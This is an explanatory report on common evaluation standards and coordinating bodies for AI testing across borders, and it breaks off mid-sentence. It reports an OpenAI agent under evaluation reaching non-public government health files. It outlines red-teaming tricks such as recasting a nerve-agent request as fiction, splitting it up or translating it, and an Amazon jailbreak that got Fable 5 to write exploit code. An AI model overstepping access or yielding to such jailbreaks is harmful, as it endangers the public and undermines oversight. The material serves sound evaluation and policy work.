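# Common evaluation standards and coordinating bodies for AI systems used across borders

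## What an AI evaluation is and who carries it out

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model or system to measure what it can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. Companies use evaluations to decide whether a model is ready for release. Governments use them to find out whether a model could help someone break into a power grid or make a chemical weapon. A developer may train a model in one country and sell it in nearly all the others, yet each government and company tests it in its own way. Common evaluation standards would be agreed specifications for how all these testers measure and report, and would be binding only where a law or contract required it. A coordinating body would organise the work that countries share. Both the standards and the coordinating bodies for AI are at an early stage.

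A model is a trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A system is the model plus whatever a company builds around it, such as standing instructions, a search tool and filters that block certain requests. An agent is a system that acts on its own over many steps, opening web pages, filling in forms or running programs. Testers need to say which of these they tested, because the same model may refuse a request inside a company's chat product but answer it once somebody switches off the filters. Most official attention goes to frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

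### The main kinds of evaluation

The simplest kind of evaluation is an automated question set, often called a benchmark. Testers put the same questions to every model and score the answers. Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built a benchmark called DualChem with the US government's testing centre. It has 600 chemistry questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale then tested roughly 30 frontier models. They generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%.

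Scale's researchers also tested whether models refused risky questions. Many of the questions are "dual-use": the same process could yield a useful material or a dangerous one. Models often flagged a question as risky and answered it anyway. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not find this pattern. Question sets like this are easy to reuse, but they become less reliable once the questions circulate, because developers may train on them, knowingly or not, and a high score then partly reflects memory. Scale says it withholds the DualChem data for that reason.

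Agent tasks are harder to build. The tester gives an agent a goal, such as booking a flight, and a harness lets it work through a real or mock airline site. The harness is the software that runs a model through a test and gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Older scoring methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies agent evaluations, told the Associated Press (*Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*) that a tester who ignores the intermediate steps can miss a huge mistake. For example, the agent might have bought two wrong tickets before the right one. Kapoor thinks no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act, even in a case this simple.

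In adversarial testing of safeguards, or red teaming, testers try to get a system to answer requests it has refused. For example, if the system declines to give instructions for making a nerve agent, a tester might rewrite the request as a scene in a novel, split it into harmless-looking fragments or translate it into a less common language. The tester records which attempts succeed and how much effort they took. The result reflects the defences more than the model's knowledge, so a company can change it quickly by adding a filter.

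The last kind of evaluation, a study of "uplift", tests people to measure how much a model adds to what they could already do. Researchers might give two groups of novices the same laboratory planning task, allow one group a search engine and the other a search engine plus the model, and compare the plans. Such trials are slow and need many volunteers. DualChem describes its benchmark as a way to study uplift for novices, but a question set can only approximate uplift, because a model's correct answer does not show that a beginner could follow it.

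### Testing is only one step of four

People have to interpret a score, such as 67% on DualChem, and decide what to do about it. Before the test, somebody has to write the standard, which specifies what to measure, how to measure it, and perhaps what level counts as dangerous. Somebody then runs the test, and somebody judges whether the result counts as dangerous. Finally, somebody with authority over the model has to act on that judgement by delaying the release, adding safeguards or letting the release go ahead.

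Public debate often treats these activities as one, probably because in older industries a single agency may do nearly all of them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, crash-tests cars, analyses and publishes the data, sets national standards and can order recalls. In AI, the work is divided among organisations. A developer may write its own standard, run its own test and judge its own result, while a government institute runs a separate test and can only send the developer its findings. A government that says it "tests" frontier models is usually claiming only the power to run tests, and often only with permission.

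### Who tests frontier models at the end of 2026

Access is what separates the testers from one another. In nearly every case the developer decides how much of it to give.

| Tester | What it can reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Everything, including the weights, unfinished versions and the model without filters | Their own property |
| UK AISI, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute | Models before and after release, as far as the developer agrees | Consent |
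| CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The same, plus any model whose weights are public | Consent; public weights need none |
| US government under its 2026 framework | Models with advanced cyber capabilities, for up to 30 days before early partners get them | Consent |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market | Law |
| Other national institutes | What developers grant, public weights and public products | Mostly consent |
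| Third-party evaluators | What the contract with the developer allows | Consent |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is unusual because the EU's AI Act lets it require access for an evaluation. Several of the other national institutes work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency. It is now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the older abbreviation is still common. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* reports that President Trump signed an order in late September 2026 directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and that the new term covers the same technologies for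 now.

The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Earlier agreements gave NIST access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after public release. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that those agreements left out other frontier companies and did not provide for public transparency about the testing. The centre can assess a model without an agreement if the developer publishes its weights, as it did with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. NIST has also given the centre the job of guarding against unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology, and other governments will bear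 that in mind when they read its results.

They may have few results to read. In November 2026 the Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why reports on the safety of particular systems had ceased. Under the centre's new name, NIST still lists guidance on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation, so the centre seems to have stopped publishing only its findings about particular models. Two unnamed former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics fear that political staff could soften the findings. Others think the centre could gain prominence and money from being close to the president.

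Third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither a model's developer nor its customer, have become more prominent over the same months. Anthropic and OpenAI said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", and on 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes an independent outside assessment of each company's safety practices. The Center for AI Safety judged in its newsletter, *AISN #83*, that these commitments go little further than earlier ones. All of them are voluntary, and a company that invites an evaluator in can also restrict what the evaluator sees or stop using that evaluator.

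### Money and staff

Congress appropriated $1.85 billion for NIST in its previous budget round, including $55 million for AI research and measurement, and allocated $10 million to CAISI, about half of one per cent of NIST's total. The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, which would give UK AISI roughly $80 million a year. The ratio is too rough to support more than an order-of-magnitude estimate, but differences in accounting are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

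The agency gave no headcount for either body, but it described departures from CAISI and several directors who served only briefly. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, his replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also acting director. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models CAISI tests, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. NIST's budget slides for fiscal 2027 list an extra $17.0 million for AI, but that figure is for NIST as a whole.

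### The US voluntary testing framework

The most important American change of 2026 largely bypasses CAISI. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up two things in consultation with NIST.

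One is a classified process for benchmarking the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The other is a voluntary framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer can also help the government choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. Some press accounts have mistakenly counted the 30 days back from the public launch instead of the release to partners.

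An earlier draft had 90 days. Industry figures and presidential advisers lobbied against that version, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. One of them, the technology investor David Sacks, said afterwards that the government meant to cover only models that bring a real jump in cyber capability, not routine updates.

A developer can decline to take part without breaking any rule. An executive order directs federal agencies, and this one expressly rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance of new models. The Congressional Research Service notes that coverage could have gaps if big developers stay out, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the administration, acting separately from this testing framework, has required Anthropic to suspend access to a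 model with advanced cyber capabilities.

The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. An official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and mentioned a meeting with industry the next day, but gave no details of the contents. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration had withheld the document, the testing metrics and the start date. The public can read the order and knows that a framework exists, but the Federation of American Scientists found in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that in October there was still no public definition of a covered model and no published criteria for trusted partners.

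Some secrecy is reasonable, since a published cyber benchmark would soon turn up in training data and might help attackers. The Federation's narrower objection is that the NSA's director has authority over both the standard and whether a model meets it, and that no outside expert can catch an error. The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, do the assessing while the agencies keep the final decision. This would take time and money, but would separate testing from judging without publishing the questions.

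### One model in three countries

Suppose that an American company trains a model in Texas, runs it on servers in Ireland and sells access to a hospital in Ghana.

While the model is still in Texas, the company can test it as it likes. CAISI can test it under an agreement, and the federal government can examine it under the August framework if the NSA's director counts it as covered and the company takes part. UK AISI could also test it, even though nothing has happened in Britain, because its access depends on the company's consent.

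The AI Act applies when a company offers a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the servers are, so moving the model to Irish servers has a limited effect. The EU AI Office can require access if the company also sells to European customers, but its claim is much weaker if the Irish data centre serves only customers elsewhere.

Ghanaian officials are the last to get access to the model. They could query it through the same interface as the hospital, but the company's filters would be in place, they couldn't inspect the weights, and they might not notice when the company switches to a new version. They can more easily exercise authority over the hospital, by forbidding it to use the product, than over a developer in Texas. If the company had published the weights, they could test the model without asking anyone, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2, provided they could find the computers and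 specialists.

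## Why common standards may be needed, and the arguments against them

The hospital in Ghana relies on tests that Ghanaian officials can't run and may never see. People who want common evaluation standards start from cases like this one and make four arguments. AI can do harm across borders, but a government's authority mostly stops at its own border. Testers who follow different protocols (the full written procedures for their evaluations) get results that nobody can compare. Every regulator repeats the same work. A developer can also release a model first in the country that tests least.

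### Harm crosses borders, but authority mostly does not

A government can regulate the companies on its territory and the products on its market. It can do little about a model that somebody abroad uses to attack its power grid, or about a test that goes wrong in another country. Australia learned this in 2026, when an OpenAI agent under evaluation reached non-public files on a government health statistics portal, an incident covered in Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

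The developer's home government is the exception, because its decisions can affect users everywhere. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government issued an export control directive ordering the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time.

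Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* confirms the order and its reversal. The government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the order was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model.

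The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. They had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit. These results deserve some caution because Anthropic was testing a complaint about its own product. It is easier to accept Anthropic's more general point that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was, and that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

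A shared severity scale would have given officials and the company something definite to argue about, and regulators elsewhere could have checked the finding against it. But it wouldn't have stopped the order. The United States would still have had legal power over an American company, and users in Europe would still have lost access. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a European Commission spokesperson said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners", but Washington made the decision. The cross-border argument therefore supports shared evidence and early warnings much more strongly than it supports the hope that a testing standard would give other countries some control.

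### Results that nobody can compare

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on its harness, the software around it. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, scored 45.9% on *SWE-bench Pro*, a set of software engineering tasks, with a standardised harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, according to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026). On a different benchmark, changing the harness moved one model's score by nearly 48 percentage points. Researchers routinely present gains of 2 to 4 points as progress. If a regulator had set a threshold of 50% on *SWE-bench Pro*, Opus 4.5 would have been above it with Claude Code and below it with the standardised harness.

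Readers often can't tell which software produced a reported result. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 101,955 reported results for 5,816 models from 30 organisations. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result was missing. Converting the scores to a common scale afterwards can't fix this. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests for models that handle images as well as text, leaves scores as originally reported because the prompts, numerical precision and graders all differed.

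A common test would not suit every purpose. The standardised harness gave Opus 4.5 its lower score, and an attacker would use whichever tool worked best. A regulator who wants to rank models needs one harness for all of them, while a regulator who wants to know the worst a model can do needs testers who try hard with several. Both need a record of what the tester did. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format for such records and lets testers keep their own harnesses, whose output files are otherwise incompatible. A shared format would require much less of testers than a common test, and it would remove a good part of the confusion.

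### The cost of repeating tests

Suppose 8 developers each release one frontier model and 10 jurisdictions each test all of them. That makes 8 × 10 = 80 rounds of testing. If one competent body tests each model and the other nine jurisdictions accept its result, 8 rounds are enough, which is 72 fewer, or a 90% reduction.

The figure leaves out most of what a finance ministry would ask about. It is based on the assumptions that every round costs the same and that the other nine jurisdictions spend nothing. In practice, those jurisdictions would read the report and probably repeat part of the work. If each of them spends a fraction *f* of a full round on checking, the total becomes 8 + 72*f* rounds. That is 26 rounds when *f* is a quarter, still a large saving, but there is no saving when *f* is 1. Somebody must also pay to write the protocol, run a secretariat and move confidential results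 safely between countries. Some tests, such as those in a country's own languages, would still have to be done locally.

The 80 rounds are also hypothetical, because most countries have no test of their own to repeat. Sharing would give Ghana evidence it couldn't otherwise pay for, which seems a better reason to share than the money richer governments would save.

Repeated testing can also be useful. Before Fable 5's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break its safeguards. Amazon's researchers still reported a bypass, which Anthropic then trained a new filter to block. Another red teamer tries different things and may find something new, while rerunning an automated question set under identical conditions yields far less. The argument that duplication is wasteful therefore works best for routine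 tests of the second kind. Chemical regulators have long saved money by accepting one another's data from such routine tests.

### Releasing where testing is weakest

OpenAI has warned that "regulatory arbitrage", meaning the choice of a location for its lighter rules, will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes and criticises this warning, which it treats as part of a wider case against regulation. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) similarly expects providers to exploit differences between EU countries' sandboxes, the schemes in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision.

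These are forecasts, and OpenAI has an interest in lighter rules. The events of June 2026 fit the forecasts poorly. The strictest intervention came from the developers' home government, and OpenAI delayed the full public launch of its GPT-5.6 model at that government's request. Launching outside Europe first also gains a company some months at most, because the AI Act still applies once it wants European customers.

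Published weights are the exception, because once a developer releases them from a permissive country, anyone can download them and no regulator can recall them. One country with weak rules can therefore undo the precautions of all the others. Even so, agreement among all governments may not be necessary. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), which borrows from banking regulation, proposes baseline standards and suggests that alignment among the United States, the EU and a third major jurisdiction would do much to deter regulatory arbitrage.

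### Two games with different remedies

Countries may fail to cooperate because they haven't settled on the same method, or because each would gain by leaving the work to others. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, warned political scientists against treating every failure of cooperation as the second kind. The difference matters for AI testing because an agreement that solves one problem may be useless or needlessly burdensome for the other.

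For example, two institutes can each record their test results in format X or format Y. Each cell in the table below shows Institute A's gain first and Institute B's second. The numbers are invented.

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses format X** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A uses format Y** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the institutes choose different formats, neither can use the other's results and both get nothing. Once both use X, an institute that switches alone falls from 3 to 0, so neither has a reason to switch. The same is true of Y, where the fall is from 2 to 0. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Its stable outcomes are the ones where everybody does the same thing, like driving on the same side of the road.

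An agreement of this kind needs a forum for choosing a format, a published specification and a procedure for changing it together later. It hardly needs inspectors. It may still be hard to reach, because an institute that has built its software around format X will want the others to convert. X might then be worth 3 to A and 2 to B, while format Y is worth 2 to A and 3 to B. They will argue over which to adopt, but either format leaves both better off than no agreement.

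Strict testing is costly, and countries can have an incentive to avoid it. Suppose two countries choose between strict and light testing. A country that tests lightly gets new models sooner and attracts investment, and it still benefits when the other country's testers find dangerous flaws.

| | B tests strictly | B tests lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests strictly** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A tests lightly** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

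If B tests strictly, A gets 4 by testing lightly and 3 by testing strictly. If B tests lightly, A gets 1 by testing lightly and 0 by testing strictly. A therefore does better by testing lightly whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both test lightly and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested strictly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and *Elements of Game Theory* (2015) attributes the paradox to the conflict between individual and collective rationality.

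A published specification does not change these payoffs. Each country needs a way to see whether the other is really testing, and there must be some consequence if it isn't. Any penalty larger than 1 is enough. A penalty of 2, for example, cuts the payoff for undercutting a strict partner from 4 to 2, which is less than the 3 from staying strict. It also cuts the payoff when both test lightly from 1 to −1, which is worse than the 0 from being strict alone. The penalty could be a loss of market access or of early access to shared findings. Repetition can have the same effect. If each country will abandon strict testing for good once the other does, cooperation can last provided both value the next round at least a third as much as the present one. That threat also works only if each can see what the other does.

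Whether strict testing creates this dilemma depends on the risk. A government that mainly wants to protect its own hospitals may find strict tests worthwhile whatever its neighbours do, in which case there is no dilemma. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that free riding is likely where a measure protects everyone but burdens only those who slow down. He cites experiments modelled on climate change in which players stopped contributing once they didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay, even when they preferred the cooperative outcome. Frontier AI has no agreed thresholds either. Agreeing on a common way to measure danger is mostly a coordination problem, and solving it would make it easier to tell who is testing properly. But countries could sincerely adopt the common method and still run very few tests.

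### The case against common standards

Critics say it's too soon to set common standards. In the first table, two institutes that have settled on format Y get 2 each and are stuck there, because neither can move to the better format alone. *Evolutionary games on graphs* cites the QWERTY keyboard as a case where a market settled on an inferior product. AI standards may be especially prone to this. Mengesha points out that AI's risks lack the clear boundaries of a nuclear accident or a disease outbreak, so the categories keep multiplying and the thresholds are often arbitrary. A treaty that fixed the evaluation questions used in 2026 could leave governments measuring the wrong thing for years.

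That is a good reason not to fix the questions, but a weak argument against requiring testers to record the model version, the harness, the settings and the number of attempts. That requirement will still be useful after the questions change. Standards for tasks and thresholds could have expiry dates. Waiting also has drawbacks, as the suspension in June showed, and the World Bank has advised governments not to delay their own rules until standards mature.

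A more damaging objection is that countries relying on the same test result would all share its mistakes. Sharing results is more efficient than duplicating tests, but it could also be more fragile. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a test has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous capability. If three countries run independent tests, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. If two of them accept the third's result, the chance is 20%.

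Real testers are less independent than this arithmetic assumes. They borrow the same benchmarks, use similar software and depend on the same developers for access, so three national tests may already miss much the same problems. A published protocol also lets outsiders check it for errors. But the objection rules out the full 90% saving in the earlier illustration. For the most serious risks, governments should pay for at least a second team with its own tasks and methods, and report both results in the same form.

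Large developers may also end up writing the rules. After the June suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many offensive tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily someone could obtain the technique. Under the first criterion, a jailbreak scores low if weaker public models can already do the same thing, which was Anthropic's main defence in June. The criterion may well be right, but Anthropic proposed it just after its newest product was suspended for 18 days over a finding that would score low on it.

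Smaller developers have a related worry, since a fixed compliance cost that a trillion-dollar company hardly notices could shut them out. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* treats capture by industry as a major limitation of any central coordinator, including the one it proposes. Its remedies include duties that grow with a model's capability, free compliance tools and grants for academic and non-profit builders. Mengesha would have an independent panel with rotating members set the scenarios that companies must plan for. Neither proposal removes the problem that companies know the most about their own models. But companies also lobby national regulators, and a small country negotiating alone with a large developer is probably easier to pressure than a panel that publishes its drafts.

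Sovereignty is a harder objection because countries mean different things by it. A government with no frontier developer could have to accept a risk threshold that the United States, China or a few companies chose, while the United States could find foreigners deciding when an American product is safe. Both have grounds for concern if the standard also determines what a country must allow, but much less if it covers only how to measure and report. Two governments can accept the same score and still make opposite decisions. An agreement can also set a minimum that any country may exceed.

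A standard of that sort won't give Europe back what it lost in June. Sevenard and Cook (2026), in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, distinguish the authority to make rules from control over the technology, and note that the European Commission now concedes that frontier capabilities are mostly developed outside the EU. Two researchers quoted by The Decoder disagree about the remedy, though neither proposal depends on a common test. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to build its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe can't compete with models like Mythos and should secure access through contracts, backed by credible trade threats.

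Finally, nobody yet knows the best way to test an agent or measure uplift, and regulators who try different methods may find it sooner than a committee would. Opus 4.5's higher score, for example, came from a harness that departed from the standard one. A single protocol enforced everywhere would discourage such attempts, especially by the institutes most likely to improve on it.

People learn little from rivalry, though, if they can't compare the results. When two institutes reach different conclusions about one model, an outsider needs to know whether the cause was the tasks, the harness or the definition of risk. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a largely Chinese group of companies and institutes with some foreign contributors, makes the same observation. It recommends that governments and testers begin by exchanging methods and running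 joint evaluations, and only gradually explore whether to recognise one another's results.

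## How a common test protocol for AI models is written

Before a test begins, a protocol has to settle every choice that could change the score. Testers decide which questions to ask, how to word them, how many attempts to allow and who or what marks the answers. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the national institutes' first shared guide to making these choices. The voluntary guide is for third-party evaluators, especially new ones, who run existing question sets and use software to mark the answers.

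### What the Network agreed in San Diego

The guide grew out of a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, which CAISI hosted alongside NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they build or run it, and state the purpose in their report.
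- They should explain their methods and choices openly enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should fit the set-up to the question, which may be about a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use.
- They should check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, even when money is short.
- They should report each evaluation separately, along with the elicitation (the adjusting of prompts, tools and settings) that they did for it.
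- They should write headline findings that non-specialists can understand.
- They should estimate their uncertainty and test under realistic conditions.
- They should consider other languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently there.

Few testers would dispute these eight points, and this limits what the agreement achieves. Two institutes could follow all eight and still give the same model different scores, because the list doesn't specify a prompt, harness or number of attempts. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the consensus "preliminary" and notes that much of it reflects CAISI's own work. It also describes CAISI's participation as a way to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence. China is not among the Network's ten members.

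The members did not settle whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could lead to real harm, or what evaluators should do first when they lack the resources to do everything. They disagreed on how flexible a report template should be. They also had no settled view on how much to publish about dangerous capabilities or how to test whole systems instead of models.

Three institutes have since published their own answers, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible about purpose and method, but would withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. France's would first identify the decision the test is meant to inform, then run a light test to see whether a longer one is worthwhile. Singapore's argues for testing a system in a realistic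 copy of its working environment and judging both the result and how the system reached it. The Network's guide still leaves the question of priorities open.

### From a purpose to a set of questions

Suppose the hospital in Ghana hires an evaluator to find out whether its model gives nurses correct advice about medicines. Under the Network's guide, the evaluator first writes down why the hospital wants to know. If the hospital is choosing between two products, the test has to be able to detect small differences in quality. If it already has the product and fears a fatal error, the test has to be designed to find rare but serious mistakes.

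The next step is to define the "measurement construct", the specific ability the test should measure. For example, a tester can check whether a model "answers written questions about doses and drug interactions, in English and Twi, as accurately as a hospital pharmacist", but "medical knowledge" is too vague to test. The definition should also state what it leaves out, such as reading handwritten charts, and separate skills that could be confused with one another. A low score in Twi might come from weak pharmacology or weak Twi, so the evaluator needs to measure both.

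The evaluator then looks for existing question sets. Free testing software such as Inspect and Moonshot includes many public benchmarks. For each candidate, the evaluator reads some of the questions, checks how answers are marked and considers whether the developer may have trained the model on them. Very easy or very hard questions are of little use because all the models get similar scores. A human baseline helps the evaluator interpret the results, since a score of 70% looks poor if pharmacists get 95% on the same questions but impressive if they get 60%.

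Automatic marking can distort this choice. Software can easily mark a multiple-choice question about a dose, but has more trouble judging whether the model should have told the nurse to call a doctor. The Network warns that evaluators may drift towards testing whatever a machine can mark instead of what they set out to measure. It advises them to make the decision to automate a separate step, and to compare the automatic marks with human ones on a representative sample.

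### Elicitation and the three sets of questions

A model may know the answer to a question but fail it because it misunderstood the format. Elicitation is meant to remove such failures. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, on which the Network draws, describes techniques such as asking the model to break a task into parts, giving it a programming tool, or generating several answers and picking the best. It cites research in which the gains matched those from using five to twenty times as much computing power to train the model. A tester who tries only one plain prompt could badly underestimate a model.

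Adjusting the prompt until the score rises brings the opposite risk. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 questions, and with every prompt the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly. The scores will still vary by chance, and the highest of the 20 will be about 63% on average. An evaluator who reports that score overstates the model's performance by about 13 points, because the same prompt would probably score close to 50% on 50 new questions.

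The Network calls this one of the commonest and most consequential mistakes in elicitation. Its remedy is to divide the questions into three sets:

| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2 to 5 questions | Trying things by hand and seeing how the model behaves |
| Tuning | 70–80% of the questions | Comparing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of the questions | Producing the final score, once tuning is over |

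No question may appear in more than one set, and the evaluator shouldn't look at the evaluation set during tuning. If the sets share even a few questions, prompts that did well on those questions by luck, or were adapted to them, can inflate the reported score.

This protection makes the results less precise. If the hospital's evaluator has 200 questions, 4 might go into the exploratory set, 147 into the tuning set and 49 into the evaluation set. A model that gets about half the questions right would then have a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about 7 points if all 200 questions were used. The hospital could not reliably tell two products apart from the evaluation set alone if their scores differed by 10 points.

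The Network cautions that the percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of questions usually matters more. With 10,000 questions, an evaluator could tune on 500 and keep nearly 9,500 for the final score, reducing the margin to about 1 point. With only 200 questions and little need for tuning, it would make sense to keep more than 30% for the final score. The rule against overlap applies regardless of the sizes.

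### The same prompt or each model's best prompt

In an invented example, a hospital gives two models the same prompt. Model A scores 70% and model B scores 55%. The hospital then rewrites the prompt to suit B, and B scores 72%. The first comparison shows what would happen if the hospital swapped one model for the other and changed nothing else. The second is a better guide to what B could do for a hospital willing to adapt its software.

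The Network deals with this by separating grading from the way the model produces its answers. Grading should always use the same criteria and the same graders, but whether the prompts and settings should also be the same depends on the purpose. The evaluator holds everything constant to learn how a particular prompt works across models, but looks for prompts and settings that suit each model to learn what it is capable of, since a badly chosen prompt reveals little about what the model can do. As with the choice of harness, testers looking for dangerous capabilities usually need each model's best performance.

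The guide doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model's "best" score also depends on how hard the evaluator tried. If an evaluator spent two weeks tuning the setup for model A and one afternoon on model B, the scores would reflect that difference in effort. The Network asks evaluators to record every change, its effect and their reason for making it, including the settings they discarded, but it sets no common limit on tuning. A rule giving each model the same number of hours or attempts would be simple to add, and institutes could agree on it without agreeing on a prompt.

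The test should also resemble real use, so the hospital's evaluator should include the short, hurried questions that nurses type. It has to be affordable too. The Network leaves open whether a version that uses less computing power still counts as good practice, a question that matters a great deal to evaluators outside the richest countries.

### Settings, marking and repeated attempts

Several settings can change a result even when the prompt stays the same. "Temperature" controls how randomly the model chooses its words, though the Network notes that answers can vary even at zero, partly because of how providers batch requests. More reasoning effort, meaning more computation before the model answers, generally improves performance and raises the cost. Providers of the same model may also set different limits on input length, or store the model's weights at lower precision to save memory.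 The evaluator should record all of these settings and whether the safeguards were on. The hospital's test should keep them on, because the nurses will use the product that way.

Repeated attempts show how consistent a model is, but the protocol has to specify how to combine the results. Suppose a model gets a difficult question right in 20% of attempts, and the evaluator allows five independent attempts. The average score on that question will be about 20%. If one success is enough (a measure called pass@5), the chance of solving it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. If at least three attempts must succeed, the chance is about 6%. Pass@5 is more relevant to an attacker who can check each answer and try again, while the average is more useful for a nurse who asks once.

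For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as the judge and give it a rubric that sets out what each grade requires. The Network's guide recommends checking the judge against human marks and suggests using more than one judge. It also recommends marking by simple rules where the answers allow it. For example, a program can compare a dose with the correct figure, and it will give the same mark every time.

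The Network also suggests summarising results with worst-case measures when assessing risk and averages when describing typical performance, because a model that gives nurses good advice 98% of the time may still recommend a lethal dose in the remaining 2%. Both measures need an estimate of uncertainty. In a separate publication, AI 800-3, NIST applied generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for differences between questions, to results from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks. In many cases, the method gave more precise estimates of uncertainty than current techniques.

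### Logs and the report

Evaluators should start with small runs to catch faults before running the whole test. The Network wants them to keep complete logs of the model's inputs, its outputs and how the judge scored them. They should also record the versions of the model and the test code, the provider, the prompts and the settings, and label each run as a trial or final run.

Different failures can produce the same final percentage. If the hospital's model scores 60%, it may have given wrong advice, refused to discuss certain drugs, or written correct answers in a format that the marking program couldn't read. An evaluator can tell which by reading the transcripts. Comparing the score with published ones is also useful, since a large gap may mean that the provider is serving the model in a degraded state.

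The guide covers report writing in less detail. It calls for the purpose, the settings and the uncertainty. Its glossary describes preregistration, in which researchers agree on their plan before collecting any data, as best practice. If preregistration became common, readers could see whether an evaluator had changed the scoring rule after learning the results.

### What the guide leaves out

Most of the tests that governments worry about fall outside the guide. The Network excludes:

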